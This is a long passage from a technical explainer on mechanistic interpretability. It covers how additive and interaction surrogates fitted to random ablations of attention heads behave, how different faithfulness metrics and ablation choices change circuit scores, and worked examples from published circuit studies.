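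Each head's weight is the average effect of removing it, taken over the states of the other heads. Removing A reduces performance by 1 if B is present to compensate and by 4 if B is absent. When each head is absent in 10% of draws, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. Removing B has no effect if A is present and reduces performance by 3 if A is absent, which averages to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If heads are removed more often, A and B are each more likely to be without the other, so both weights rise. C's effect does not depend on the other heads, so its weight stays the same.

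Each weight is correct for the removals used to fit it, so a weight of 1.5 for head B means little unless the researcher also reports how often the other heads were removed. R² is a poor way to detect this problem, because it only changes from 0.77 to 0.81 while B's weight grows fivefold. It is highest when 75% of the heads are removed, which is where the weights differ most from the effect of removing a single head from the intact model.

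The fit with 10% removed also shows that R² can be respectable despite large errors on rare combinations of heads. Its predictions are off by at most 0.27 on six of the eight combinations. On the two where both A and B are missing, they are too high by 2.43, but these make up only 1% of the draws. If the researcher uses the same weights and intercept to predict ablations of half the heads, the pair is missing a quarter of the time and R² falls to 0.48. The correlation is still 0.82, partly because correlation doesn't measure the error in the average prediction.

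The one-at-a-time scores fail in the same way. When 10% of heads are removed, the sums of these scores correlate with the output almost as well as the regression's predictions do (0.86 against 0.88). When half are removed, the correlation is 0.72 for the sums and 0.90 for the regression.

Shah and colleagues saw the same dependence in ResNet-50, where they fitted one set of weights with 5% of components removed and another with 10%. The 5% weights predicted small ablations better, and the 10% weights predicted large ones better. In ResNet-18, weights fitted at 10% were slightly less accurate on larger ablations, with the correlation falling from 0.74 to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. These ranges are narrow, so a good score at 15% is weak evidence that the weights would predict the result of a circuit test that removes most of the model.

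The best share of components to remove therefore depends on the question. Removing a small share keeps the model close to its normal state, and Shah and colleagues chose theirs partly by checking that the ablated models' accuracy and outputs still resembled the original's. Removing a large share reveals components that can take over a job when others are gone. Fitting the weights at several shares and comparing them shows which components, like A and B, have effects that depend on other components.

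### Attention heads in vision-language models

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* applies the regression to whole attention heads to find which ones carry information from the image to the text. The researchers studied ten models that answer questions about images, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. They used 200 photographs, each with one main object that the model had to name in a single word, and kept only the cases where the model was right.

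The researchers first ablated single heads. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the ten models, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit. They suspected that other heads compensated for the missing one, as the backup head does in the three-head example, so they began removing many heads at once.

For each photograph, a random 75% of the heads were ablated in each of 10,000 draws. The output was the logit of the correct word minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rescaled to be 0 with all heads ablated and 1 with none. The weights were fitted on 80% of the draws with an elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large weights, and tested on the other 20%.

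Average R² on the unseen draws ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 across the ten models, and average correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. InternVL2.5-8B had the lowest scores and InternVL2.5-1B the highest. LLaVA-1.5-7B had an R² of 0.82 and a correlation of 0.91.

These fits are better than Phi-2's, but the ablations were gentler in one respect. The researchers replaced only what a head reads from the image, using averages over 100 photographs, and left its reading of the text intact. This probably helps explain why the models tolerated the ablation of three quarters of their heads. The unseen draws also used the same photograph and removed the same share of heads as the draws used for fitting, so the scores do not measure how well the weights predict the effect of removing only a few heads. The additive fit in the three-head example is likewise best when most heads are removed, because a head's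 backup is then rarely present to complicate its effect.

As a second check on the weights, the researchers ablated every head, then restored heads in order of weight until the rescaled logit passed 0.8. This took fewer heads than restoring them by attention to the image, by single-head ablation effect, or at random. The researchers tried fitting the weights with 12.5% to 87.5% of heads removed, and the ranking worked best when more than 50% were removed. This suits the check, which starts with all of these heads removed.

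They then did the reverse, removing the top-ranked heads from the intact model until the rescaled logit fell below 0.2. This took many more heads than reaching 0.8 had, and the gap was wider in larger models. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that heads outside the first group could also carry the information.

The weights were stable across wordings of the question. Over nine rephrasings in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average cosine similarity with the original weights was between 0.91 and 0.97, where 1 means identical proportions. A head's weight showed no clear relation to how much the head attends to the image. The method took about 0.8 hours per photograph on one GPU, or 160 hours for all 200.

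### When effects do not add up

An additive surrogate makes errors when the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present. The simplest cases are the AND gate, which outputs 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, and the OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is present and 0 otherwise.

| Gate | Weights, 10% removed | R² | Weights, 50% removed | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
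| AND | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 |
| OR | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 |

With few removals, the additive surrogate describes the AND gate well, because removing an input nearly always changes the output by the same amount. It describes the OR gate badly, because the output changes only in the rare draws that remove both inputs. With half the inputs removed, the two gates get the same weights and the same R², and only the intercept differs. The weights then no longer show whether both components are needed or either one is enough.

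An interaction term fixes this by adding a weight that applies only when all the components in a particular group are kept. In the three-head example, adding the product *ab* to the regression gives weights of 4, 3 and −1 for the single heads and −3 for the pair. The fit is exact, and the weights do not depend on the share of heads removed in the draws.

A single head's weight depends on whether the researcher codes kept heads or removed heads as 1. With kept heads coded as 1, B's weight of 3 is its effect when A is absent. If the researcher instead codes removed heads as 1 and kept heads as 0, the same function becomes 3, minus 1 for removing A, minus 0 for removing B, plus 1 for removing C, and minus a further 3 for removing A and B together. The predictions are identical, but B's own weight is now 0.

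The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and 100 components form more than 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few groups that matter without trying them all, although it works on parts of the input text, not on model components. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, methods that score words separately credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although it comes from the combination. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. The important groups correspond to the message.

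SPEX can handle about 1,000 input parts, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of about ten. They noticed that important groups tend to be built from smaller important groups. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, if a group was among the most influential, then on average more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one member were too. ProxySPEX uses this pattern in four steps:

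1. Draw random combinations in which each part is kept half the time, and record the model's outputs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. Convert the trees into a list of weights for single parts and groups, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks.
4. If it improves the fit, estimate these weights again by regression.

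The main additive method used for comparison was the LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Across four datasets of text and images, ProxySPEX's fit was about 15 to 25% better on average. With more runs, the LASSO's fit levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving, as one would expect if the LASSO was limited by its lack of interactions rather than by too little data.

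The method relies on the nested pattern, in which influential groups of components contain influential subgroups. Suppose an output is 1 only when exactly one of two components is kept. With half the components removed, each component's individual weight is zero and the pair's weight accounts for all the variation in the output, so the individual weights don't help find the pair. Butler and colleagues found that the boosted trees did poorly in simulations with large groups and no influential subgroups.

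### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They tested three groups of three layers, from the start (1–3), middle (14–16) and end (30–32) of the model, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads to keep and set the outputs of the other heads to zero. They scaled up the remaining outputs in each layer to compensate, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each group took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

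They then fitted ProxySPEX and the LASSO to the same 5,000 results and used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep at several target sizes. As a baseline, they took the best of 5,000 random subsets of the right size. On the 111 remaining questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the LASSO or by random search, for every group of layers and every size they tested.

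This is a harder test than predicting random ablations, because choosing the set with the best predicted score favours sets whose scores the surrogate overestimates. Random subsets keep about half the heads, so the surrogate also has to extrapolate when it selects a much smaller set. The result supports using interaction terms to choose heads, but it comes from one model and one school subject. With 111 questions, each answer changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

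The fitted weights also show how much of the variation in accuracy comes from single heads and how much from groups. In the three-head example with half the heads removed, single heads account for 81% of the variance and the pair A and B accounts for the other 19%, which the additive surrogate leaves unexplained. In Llama, the share due to interactions increased markedly in the deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

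These cannot be backup heads of the kind in the example. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so removing one cannot change what another computes, and a backup head has to be in a later layer than the head it replaces. Heads in the same layer can still interact, because later components combine their outputs non-linearly and because accuracy changes only when the combined effect is large enough to alter an answer. The experiment's rescaling also links them, since removing one head amplifies all the others in its layer. Butler and colleagues used the same rescaling in all three groups of layers, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase with depth, but its effect could differ between groups. Repeating the experiment without rescaling, and with a logit difference instead of accuracy, would help separate these causes.

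### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Kang et al. and Butler et al. both report a score called faithfulness, which they define as the surrogate's R², without refitting, over all combinations of kept and removed parts. They estimate it from random combinations, using 10,000 per input for SPEX and 1,000 for ProxySPEX. In research on circuits, faithfulness usually means how closely the model's behaviour is preserved when a researcher keeps the selected components and ablates the rest.

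Faithfulness in the first sense describes a set of predictions, and in the second a set of components. With its interaction term, the surrogate for the three-head example has an R² of 1. It correctly predicts that head C alone gives an output of −1, where the intact model gives 3. So the surrogate is perfectly faithful in SPEX's sense, while the set containing only C is not faithful at all in the sense used for circuits. The vision-language study reports R² under its own name and reserves "faithfulness" for the rescaled logit that the model reaches when only the selected heads can read the image.

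## Faithfulness when only the selected components are kept

To test whether a set of components is faithful in the sense used for circuits, researchers run the model with only those components working:

1. Choose the prompts, an ablation method and a score, such as the logit difference.
2. Run the intact model on every prompt and average the score.
3. Run the model again with the whole complement ablated, and let the selected components recompute their outputs from what now reaches them.
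4. Compare the two averages.

The kept components recompute their outputs in step 3, so the result can differ from the sum of their direct contributions in the intact model. For example, name mover heads directly contribute much of the logit difference, but they may do badly when kept without the S-inhibition heads that steer them.

In the three-head example with zero ablation, the runs give:

| Heads kept | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 3 | Mean | Share of intact mean |
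|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 100% |
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 133% |
| B | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 100% |
| C | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −33% |
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 133% |
| A and C | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 100% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Keeping only head A overshoots the intact output, because ablating C removes the only head that reduces support for the answer. Keeping A and C reproduces the intact output on every prompt. Keeping only B does too, because ablating A activates B. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the intact model uses the kept components.

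### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied this test to their 26 heads, mean-ablating the other heads and leaving the MLP layers running. They write *F* for the logit difference averaged over the task's sentences, and measure faithfulness by the gap

|*F*(full model) − *F*(circuit)|.

The full model's average is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit's average is 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. The loss looks larger as odds for the right name, which fall from 35:1 to 22:1.

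With every head ablated, the average logit difference should be close to zero. Only attention moves information between positions, so once averages replace all the heads' outputs, the scores at the end of the sentence no longer depend on which names it contains. Because the names are random, the model then can't favour the right one on average, and a preference that remained without the heads would have made the 87% less impressive.

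Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers, two induction heads and one duplicate token head. Its gap is 0.1, so by this measure it does slightly better than the full circuit of 26 heads. Any reason to prefer the larger circuit has to come from tests other than faithfulness.

The circuit and the model can also have similar averages but disagree on individual prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt, while the circuit's is 2 on half of them and 5 on the other half. The gap between the averages is zero, but the circuit is off by 1.5 on every prompt. A researcher can detect this by taking the absolute difference on each prompt before averaging.

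### Five measures of faithfulness

In the formulas below, "set" stands for a run with only the selected set kept, and "none" for a baseline run without the behaviour. *P* is the probability the full model assigns to each token *t*, and *Q* is the probability the selected set assigns to it. *L* is the loss, the negative log probability of the actual next token, averaged over the text.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect score |
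|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | absolute value of *F*(model) − *F*(set) | 0 |
| Ratio to the full model | *F*(set) / *F*(model) | 1 |
| Normalised ratio | (*F*(set) − *F*(none)) / (*F*(model) − *F*(none)) | 1 |
| KL divergence | Σ *P*(*t*) ln(*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)) | 0 |
| Loss recovered | (*L*(none) − *L*(set)) / (*L*(none) − *L*(model)) | 1 |

The absolute gap doesn't show whether the set does too much or too little. In the three-head example, A alone overshoots by 1, and B and C together fall short by 1, so both sets have a gap of 1. The gap also has to be judged relative to the model's average. A gap of 0.46 is modest when the average is 3.56, but would be nearly as large as the average itself if the average were 0.5.

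Dividing by the full model's score expresses the result as a fraction of that score, but the ratio can include effects that the selected components did not produce. Suppose the three-head model also had an MLP layer that always adds 3 to the logit difference and is never ablated. The full model's mean logit difference would be 6. If no heads were kept, the mean would still be 3, so an empty set of heads would score 50%.

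The normalised ratio corrects for this by subtracting the baseline from both numbers, so the empty set scores 0. Papers define the baseline differently. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) follows Marks and colleagues in using a run with everything ablated. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) uses the intact model's run on a corrupted prompt, altered so that the right answer changes.

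A researcher also has to decide whether to average before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues' 87% is a ratio of two averages, while Hanna and Mueller compute a ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios. The two methods can give very different results when the full model's score is close to the baseline on some prompts. Suppose the baseline is 0, the full model scores 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the selected set scores 4 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 122%. The ratios for the two prompts are 100% and 1,000%, and their average is 550%.

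KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, so it can detect changes that leave the logit difference the same. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 48%, "John" 2% and all other words 50%, while the selected set gives 24%, 1% and 75%. The logit difference is 3.18 in both cases, so the first three measures show perfect agreement. The KL divergence is 0.14 if the other words keep their relative proportions. Including the other words is an advantage when the claim is about how the model predicts the next word, but it adds irrelevant changes when the claim is only about the choice between the two names.

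KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel in the average. However, it doesn't show whether the selected components favour the right answer too strongly or too weakly, and it has no upper limit. McDougall and colleagues' formula converts it into a percentage by comparing it with the divergence of an ablated baseline.

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the ablated baseline's loss. If the full model's loss is 3, the selected set's is 3.4 and the baseline's is 7, the set recovers 90% of the loss. If a harsher ablation raises the baseline's loss to 11 and the set's loss stays the same, the figure rises to 95%. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average, as they did in McDougall and colleagues' net change in loss.

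Correlating the outputs of the two runs across prompts would again hide head A's overshoot and give it a perfect 1.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

The ratio and the normalised ratio can both fall outside the range 0 to 1. When the full model scores above the baseline, a score above 1 means that the selected set favours the answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because the complement contains components that work against the answer, like head C. A normalised ratio below 0 means that the set favours the answer less than the baseline does. Head C alone, for example, scores −33%. Loss recovered can also fall outside this range, since a set may predict the text better than the full model or worse than the ablated one.

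Hanna and Mueller's results on garden path sentences, whose beginnings suggest one structure but allow another, include a very high score. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", then "the bill" is the object of "signed", but if "was" follows, "the bill" begins a new clause. A full stop and "was" separate the two readings of "The guitarist knew the song" in a similar way. The score was the difference between the logits of the two continuations.

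Their components were features from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features with the largest estimated effects on the choice, set the rest to zero and measured the normalised ratio.

| Model | Sentence type | Features selected | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
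| Pythia-70M | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

The score of 3.48 means the selected features moved the logit difference about 3.5 times as far from the baseline as the full model did. Hanna and Mueller think their selection missed many features that push the model towards the garden path reading, the one most readers reach first. Averaging the ratios could also have raised the score if the full model stayed close to the baseline on a few sentences.

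Lowering the threshold admitted more features and moved the score towards 1, though not steadily. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to examine by hand. The paper therefore doesn't claim to describe the full mechanism.

The selected features still matter to the model. Hanna and Mueller set some of the ones they could interpret to high or low values in Pythia and tested the effect on nearly 8,000 sentences of each type. The model's preferred reading reversed in both cases, whereas changing random features had little effect. A set of components can therefore strongly influence a behaviour without being enough to produce it.

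### Components kept for free

Faithfulness also depends on which components a researcher never ablates. These keep working in every run, but they usually don't count towards the size of the selected set. Wang and colleagues kept all the MLP layers. Marks and colleagues kept roughly the first quarter of the layers. Hanna and Mueller later kept all the embedding and first-layer features in Pythia, and all the features of the first three layers in Gemma.

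One reason to keep early features is that many of them only detect a particular word. If the word occurs in a single test sentence, its detector has little effect on average and doesn't pass the selection threshold. But ablating the detector would still remove the information that the word is present, and the model could not do the task on that sentence.

Depending on the baseline, the selected set's score can include the free components' own contribution. In the three-head model with the extra MLP layer, suppose a researcher keeps only head C and leaves the MLP running. The output is −1 + 3 = 2, against 6 for the full model. If the baseline ablates the MLP layer as well, its mean is 0 and the set scores 2/6 = 33%, so C looks helpful. If the baseline leaves the MLP layer running, its mean is 3 and the set scores (2 − 3)/(6 − 3) = −33%, so C looks harmful.

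Hanna and Mueller's baseline ablates every feature, so their scores include whatever the free early layers achieve alone. A researcher can separate this from the selected set's contribution by also reporting the score when only the free components are kept.

Rai and colleagues tested whether models close code such as "print(str(501" with the right number of parentheses. For each prompt, they made a corrupted version by doubling one opening parenthesis. They kept the selected heads and all the feed-forward (MLP) layers, and replaced the other heads' outputs with their values on the corrupted prompt. GPT-2 small scored 0.96 on the easiest task with only one head kept, at a single position.

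Feed-forward layers can't bring in information about the opening parentheses from other positions. If the last token is the same in both prompts and the researchers keep no heads, the output at that position equals the output on the corrupted prompt, and the score is 0. But if they keep one head, every later feed-forward layer can respond to and amplify its output. The score of 0.96 therefore measures the combined effect of one head and the feed-forward layers after it.

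The score is also lenient. Rai and colleagues replace the logit difference with the correct token's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. They only test prompts that the full model gets right, so this quotient is always 1 for the full model, and no circuit can score above 1. Suppose the full model gives the correct token a logit of 20, which is 5 more than any other token gets. On the corrupted prompt, the correct token's logit is 15 and the highest is 20, so the quotient is 0.75. A circuit that gives the correct token 18 and another token 17.9 has a quotient of 1 and perfect faithfulness, although the correct token's lead has shrunk from 5 to 0.1. A circuit that gives the correct token 17 and another token 17.2 predicts the wrong token, but its quotient is about 0.99 and its faithfulness is 0.95. Rai and colleagues count a circuit as faithful if it averages at least 0.9.

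### How the score changes with the size of the set

Every choice of set gives one faithfulness score. If a researcher ranks the components and adds them one at a time, the scores form a curve that runs from the empty set to the full model. A threshold such as 0.9 picks a single point on this curve. Rai and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of replacing each one alone, and report these numbers of heads for circuits that reach 0.9:

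| Model | One parenthesis | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

A head at two positions counts twice, so the count for GPT-2 small can exceed the model's 144 heads. Dashes mark tasks that the model never gets right. A faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit, since a circuit that scores 0.90 can have 5 heads or 8,179. Thousands of heads may not be necessary even where the count is that high, because heads are ranked by their separate effects, and a head can rank low if others compensate for it.

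The curve can fall as more components are kept. In the three-head example, adding the heads in the order A, C, B gives scores of 0%, 133%, 100% and 100%. The order A, B, C gives 0%, 133%, 133% and 100%. Every curve ends at 100%, since keeping all the components leaves the model intact.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits, summarises the whole curve with two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and it suits a search for components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, where lower is better. It suits a search for components that reproduce the model's behaviour, including those that work against the answer.

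With set size measured as a share of the three heads and straight lines between the points, the areas are:

| Order of adding heads | Area under the curve | Area between the curve and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| A, B, C | 1.06 | 0.31 |

The order A, B, C scores better on area under the curve because it adds the opposing head C last. Distance from 1 gives the better score to A, C, B, which matches the intact model after two heads.

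Another way to judge a method is to count how many components its circuit shares with a published one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argued in 2024 that researchers should measure faithfulness instead. Measuring overlap assumes that the published circuit is correct and gives every component equal weight. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit contains only half of their 26 heads, yet it comes closer to the full model's average.

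Overlap also fails as a measure when different components can have the same effect. Rai and colleagues found two sets of four heads in Pythia-6.9B with no head in common. Amplifying either set raised the model's accuracy on four closing parentheses from 83% to about 100%. If two methods each found a different one of these sets, their results would have no overlap despite the sets' similar effect on accuracy.

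### A circuit for learning from examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports results in which these choices change the conclusion. It studies how a model picks up a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. A typical prompt lists up to twelve sentences, each followed by a made-up label, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. Pleasant sentences might get "foo" and complaints "bar". The paper measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. For single-token labels, this equals the logit difference.

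Their main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads. In their account, heads in the middle layers write each example sentence's class into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads attend to the labels of sentences in the same class as the new sentence and copy those labels. "Copier" heads in the last layers turn the result into logits, and "brake" heads make the most recent label less likely. Other heads detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the reader heads mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and copy no label.

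Gao and Gao first split the margin into the direct contributions of all components, which added up to the model's own margin with an average error of 0.045. The margin averaged 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 and attention in the nine layers before them contributed 0.14, while the late MLP layers subtracted 0.11.

The researchers point out that this sum is an identity, not a test of the circuit. It is also a poor measure of how much the readers matter. Ablating twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74, although all the attention in their layers directly added only 0.14 to it.

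For the faithfulness test, the researchers kept 67 heads that they had assigned roles to and replaced the outputs of all the others, but only at the last position of the prompt. Everything at earlier positions ran normally, including the heads that write each sentence's class into its label, whether or not they were among the 67. The test therefore measures whether the selected heads can read the stored information. It doesn't show whether the account of how the model stores that information is complete.

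The table shows the margins for two kinds of label, symbols such as "foo" and rare words such as "zorp".

| Heads kept at the last position | Replacement values from | Margin, symbols | Margin, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | – | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 67 named heads | average over ordinary text | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| Random set of the same size | average over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.83 |
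| None | average over ordinary text | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| 79 named heads | another prompt of the same kind | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | another prompt of the same kind | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | another prompt of the same kind | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | another prompt of the same kind | 1.44 | 2.40 |

When the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages over ordinary text, keeping the 67 heads worked no better than keeping random heads or none. Gao and Gao attribute this to the replacement values, which are 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages over the task's own prompts are. Replacing about a thousand outputs with such values gives the late layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. If this explanation is right, every set of heads fails the test, so it can't show that the 67 heads are no better than random ones.

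They then took the replacement values from prompts with the same pair of labels and added 12 heads, which they found by ablating heads one at a time. The resulting 79 heads kept 49% of the margin for symbols and 59% for rare words. When they averaged the replacement values over matching prompts instead of taking them from single prompts, the heads kept 60% and 77%. They summarise these results as about 60%.

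Subtracting the baseline with no heads reverses the order of the labels. With single-prompt replacements, the normalised ratio is 59% for symbols and 51% for rare words. For rare words, the model has a margin of 0.19 even with no heads kept, which the plain ratio includes in the circuit's share. By either ratio, the 79 heads clearly outperform the random set. Their exact share is uncertain, since the 95% interval for symbols runs from about 9% to 84% of the intact margin.

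Gao and Gao later added another 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words such as "animal" and "food". When they kept all 189 heads, or 16% of the model's total, the margin rose to more than twice the intact model's. The heads they left out in the last layers mostly weaken the preference for the right label, so removing them strengthens it.

Whether the larger set is an improvement depends on the measure. The ratio rises from about half of the intact margin with 79 heads to more than 200% with 189. Wang and colleagues' absolute gap gets worse, growing from 0.28 to 0.89 for symbols and from 0.47 to 1.26 for rare words. Keeping no heads gives gaps of 0.69 and 0.95, so an empty set is closer to the intact model by this measure than the 189 heads are.

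The paper's abstract states that "the named heads alone reproduce the behaviour". This is true of the enlarged set of 189 heads if reproducing the behaviour means preferring the right label at least as strongly as the intact model does. It isn't true of the original 67 heads in the test with ordinary text, or of the 79. The 189 heads don't reproduce the size of the intact model's margin for these labels, because that depends partly on components outside the set that reduce it.

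In two other models, reaching the intact margin took 107 heads (SmolLM3-3B) and 111 heads (Llama-3.2-3B). Llama came closest to matching that margin, exceeding it by 0.09 for symbols but by 0.68 for rare words.

In Qwen, the match is closest when the labels are ordinary words. The model can also guess from what these words mean, so the researchers ran each prompt twice, once with the labels exchanged, and averaged the two margins. This cancels the effect of the words' meaning and leaves the part of the margin that follows the examples. That part was 2.87 in the intact model. Keeping only the 189 heads gave a value 0.16 lower, while keeping a random set of the same size lost all of it. That result used replacement values from single prompts. With averaged replacement values, the 189 heads overshot the intact model by 0.97.

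The researchers had used prompts of this kind to choose the extra heads, which may have raised the score. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B offers a more independent check, because they didn't use it to choose any heads. In that model, the same 189 heads kept 79% of the part that follows the examples, and a random set of 189 kept none.

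## How the ablation method changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how the researcher runs the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders break an ablation test down into six choices. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

### Six choices

Granularity is the size of the parts a researcher can replace separately, such as layers, attention heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Keeping a head keeps everything it computes, so a good score for 26 heads doesn't show which part of each head's output matters. A researcher can also split a head's input into query, key and value inputs. The query and key inputs determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies. Replacing only the query input tests whether earlier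 components affect the head by changing where it attends.

Researchers can ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component. Ablating an edge replaces it for only one later component, which is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. Node ablation tests whether the selected components are enough to explain the behaviour using any connections between them, while edge ablation tests whether the listed connections are enough. Researchers can also ablate whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

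*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep all outgoing connections of the selected components. This can make a circuit look better than it is, because its components may use connections that the search never identified. For example, an artificial model in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a documented circuit of 30 connections, but keeping every outgoing connection of the same components means keeping 587.

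The replacement value determines what the circuit has to supply. With zero ablation, the circuit must supply everything the ablated components contributed, including anything that is the same on every prompt. With averages or resampled values, it only has to supply what varies across the reference distribution. Some researchers instead run the model with random noise added to the token embeddings and use the activations from that run as replacement values. Miller and colleagues warn that both zeros and noise can push the model far from its normal states.

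A circuit may include a head only at certain token positions. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the duplicate token heads work at the second "John". To test whether the circuit includes the right positions, the researcher also ablates these heads at all other positions. Leaving them intact at every position tests only whether the circuit contains the right heads.

The last two choices are the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. A researcher can run the original prompt and ablate components, or run a corrupted prompt and restore components to their values on the original one. Either intervention can target the selected set or its complement:

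| Prompt | Intervention | Components changed | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablate | Selected set | The model fails |
| Original | Ablate | Complement | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | Restore | Selected set | The model succeeds |
| Corrupted | Restore | Complement | The model still fails |

Ablating the selected set tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablating the complement and restoring the selected set both test whether the set is enough to produce the behaviour, but restoring is more lenient because the values saved from the original prompt already reflect the work of all earlier components. For example, if a researcher restores only the name movers, their outputs still reflect what the S-inhibition heads did on the original prompt. Ablating the complement removes this influence because it ablates the S-inhibition heads too.

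### Re-testing the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. With averages as replacement values, this gave the 87% reported earlier. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other choices:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher |
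| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than for the opposite order |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

The difference between resampling and averages was statistically significant when they ablated heads, but not when they ablated connections.

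The test closest to the published claim ablates connections and distinguishes between token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the listed connections alone favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. Keeping fewer connections raised the score, even though edge ablation is the stricter test. This can happen if the excluded connections, on balance, reduce the model's preference for the right name.

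The lower scores under resampling probably come from non-linear effects. Over many draws, a head's resampled outputs have the same average as its mean-ablated output, so the two methods would give the same mean logit difference if all contributions added up linearly. But later heads and MLP layers don't respond linearly, and a name from another sentence may disturb them more than an average does.

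The scores also varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which probably helps explain why averaging the percentages gives a higher figure than dividing the averages. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

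The researchers found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model. Keeping its heads only at their listed positions gave low scores, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions. The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball in Pythia-2.8B. When the researchers replaced all of the model's activations with averages, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they used resampled values instead, it was never right, because the values always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The people who discovered it were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for every component involved, so the 0% score doesn't refute their claim.

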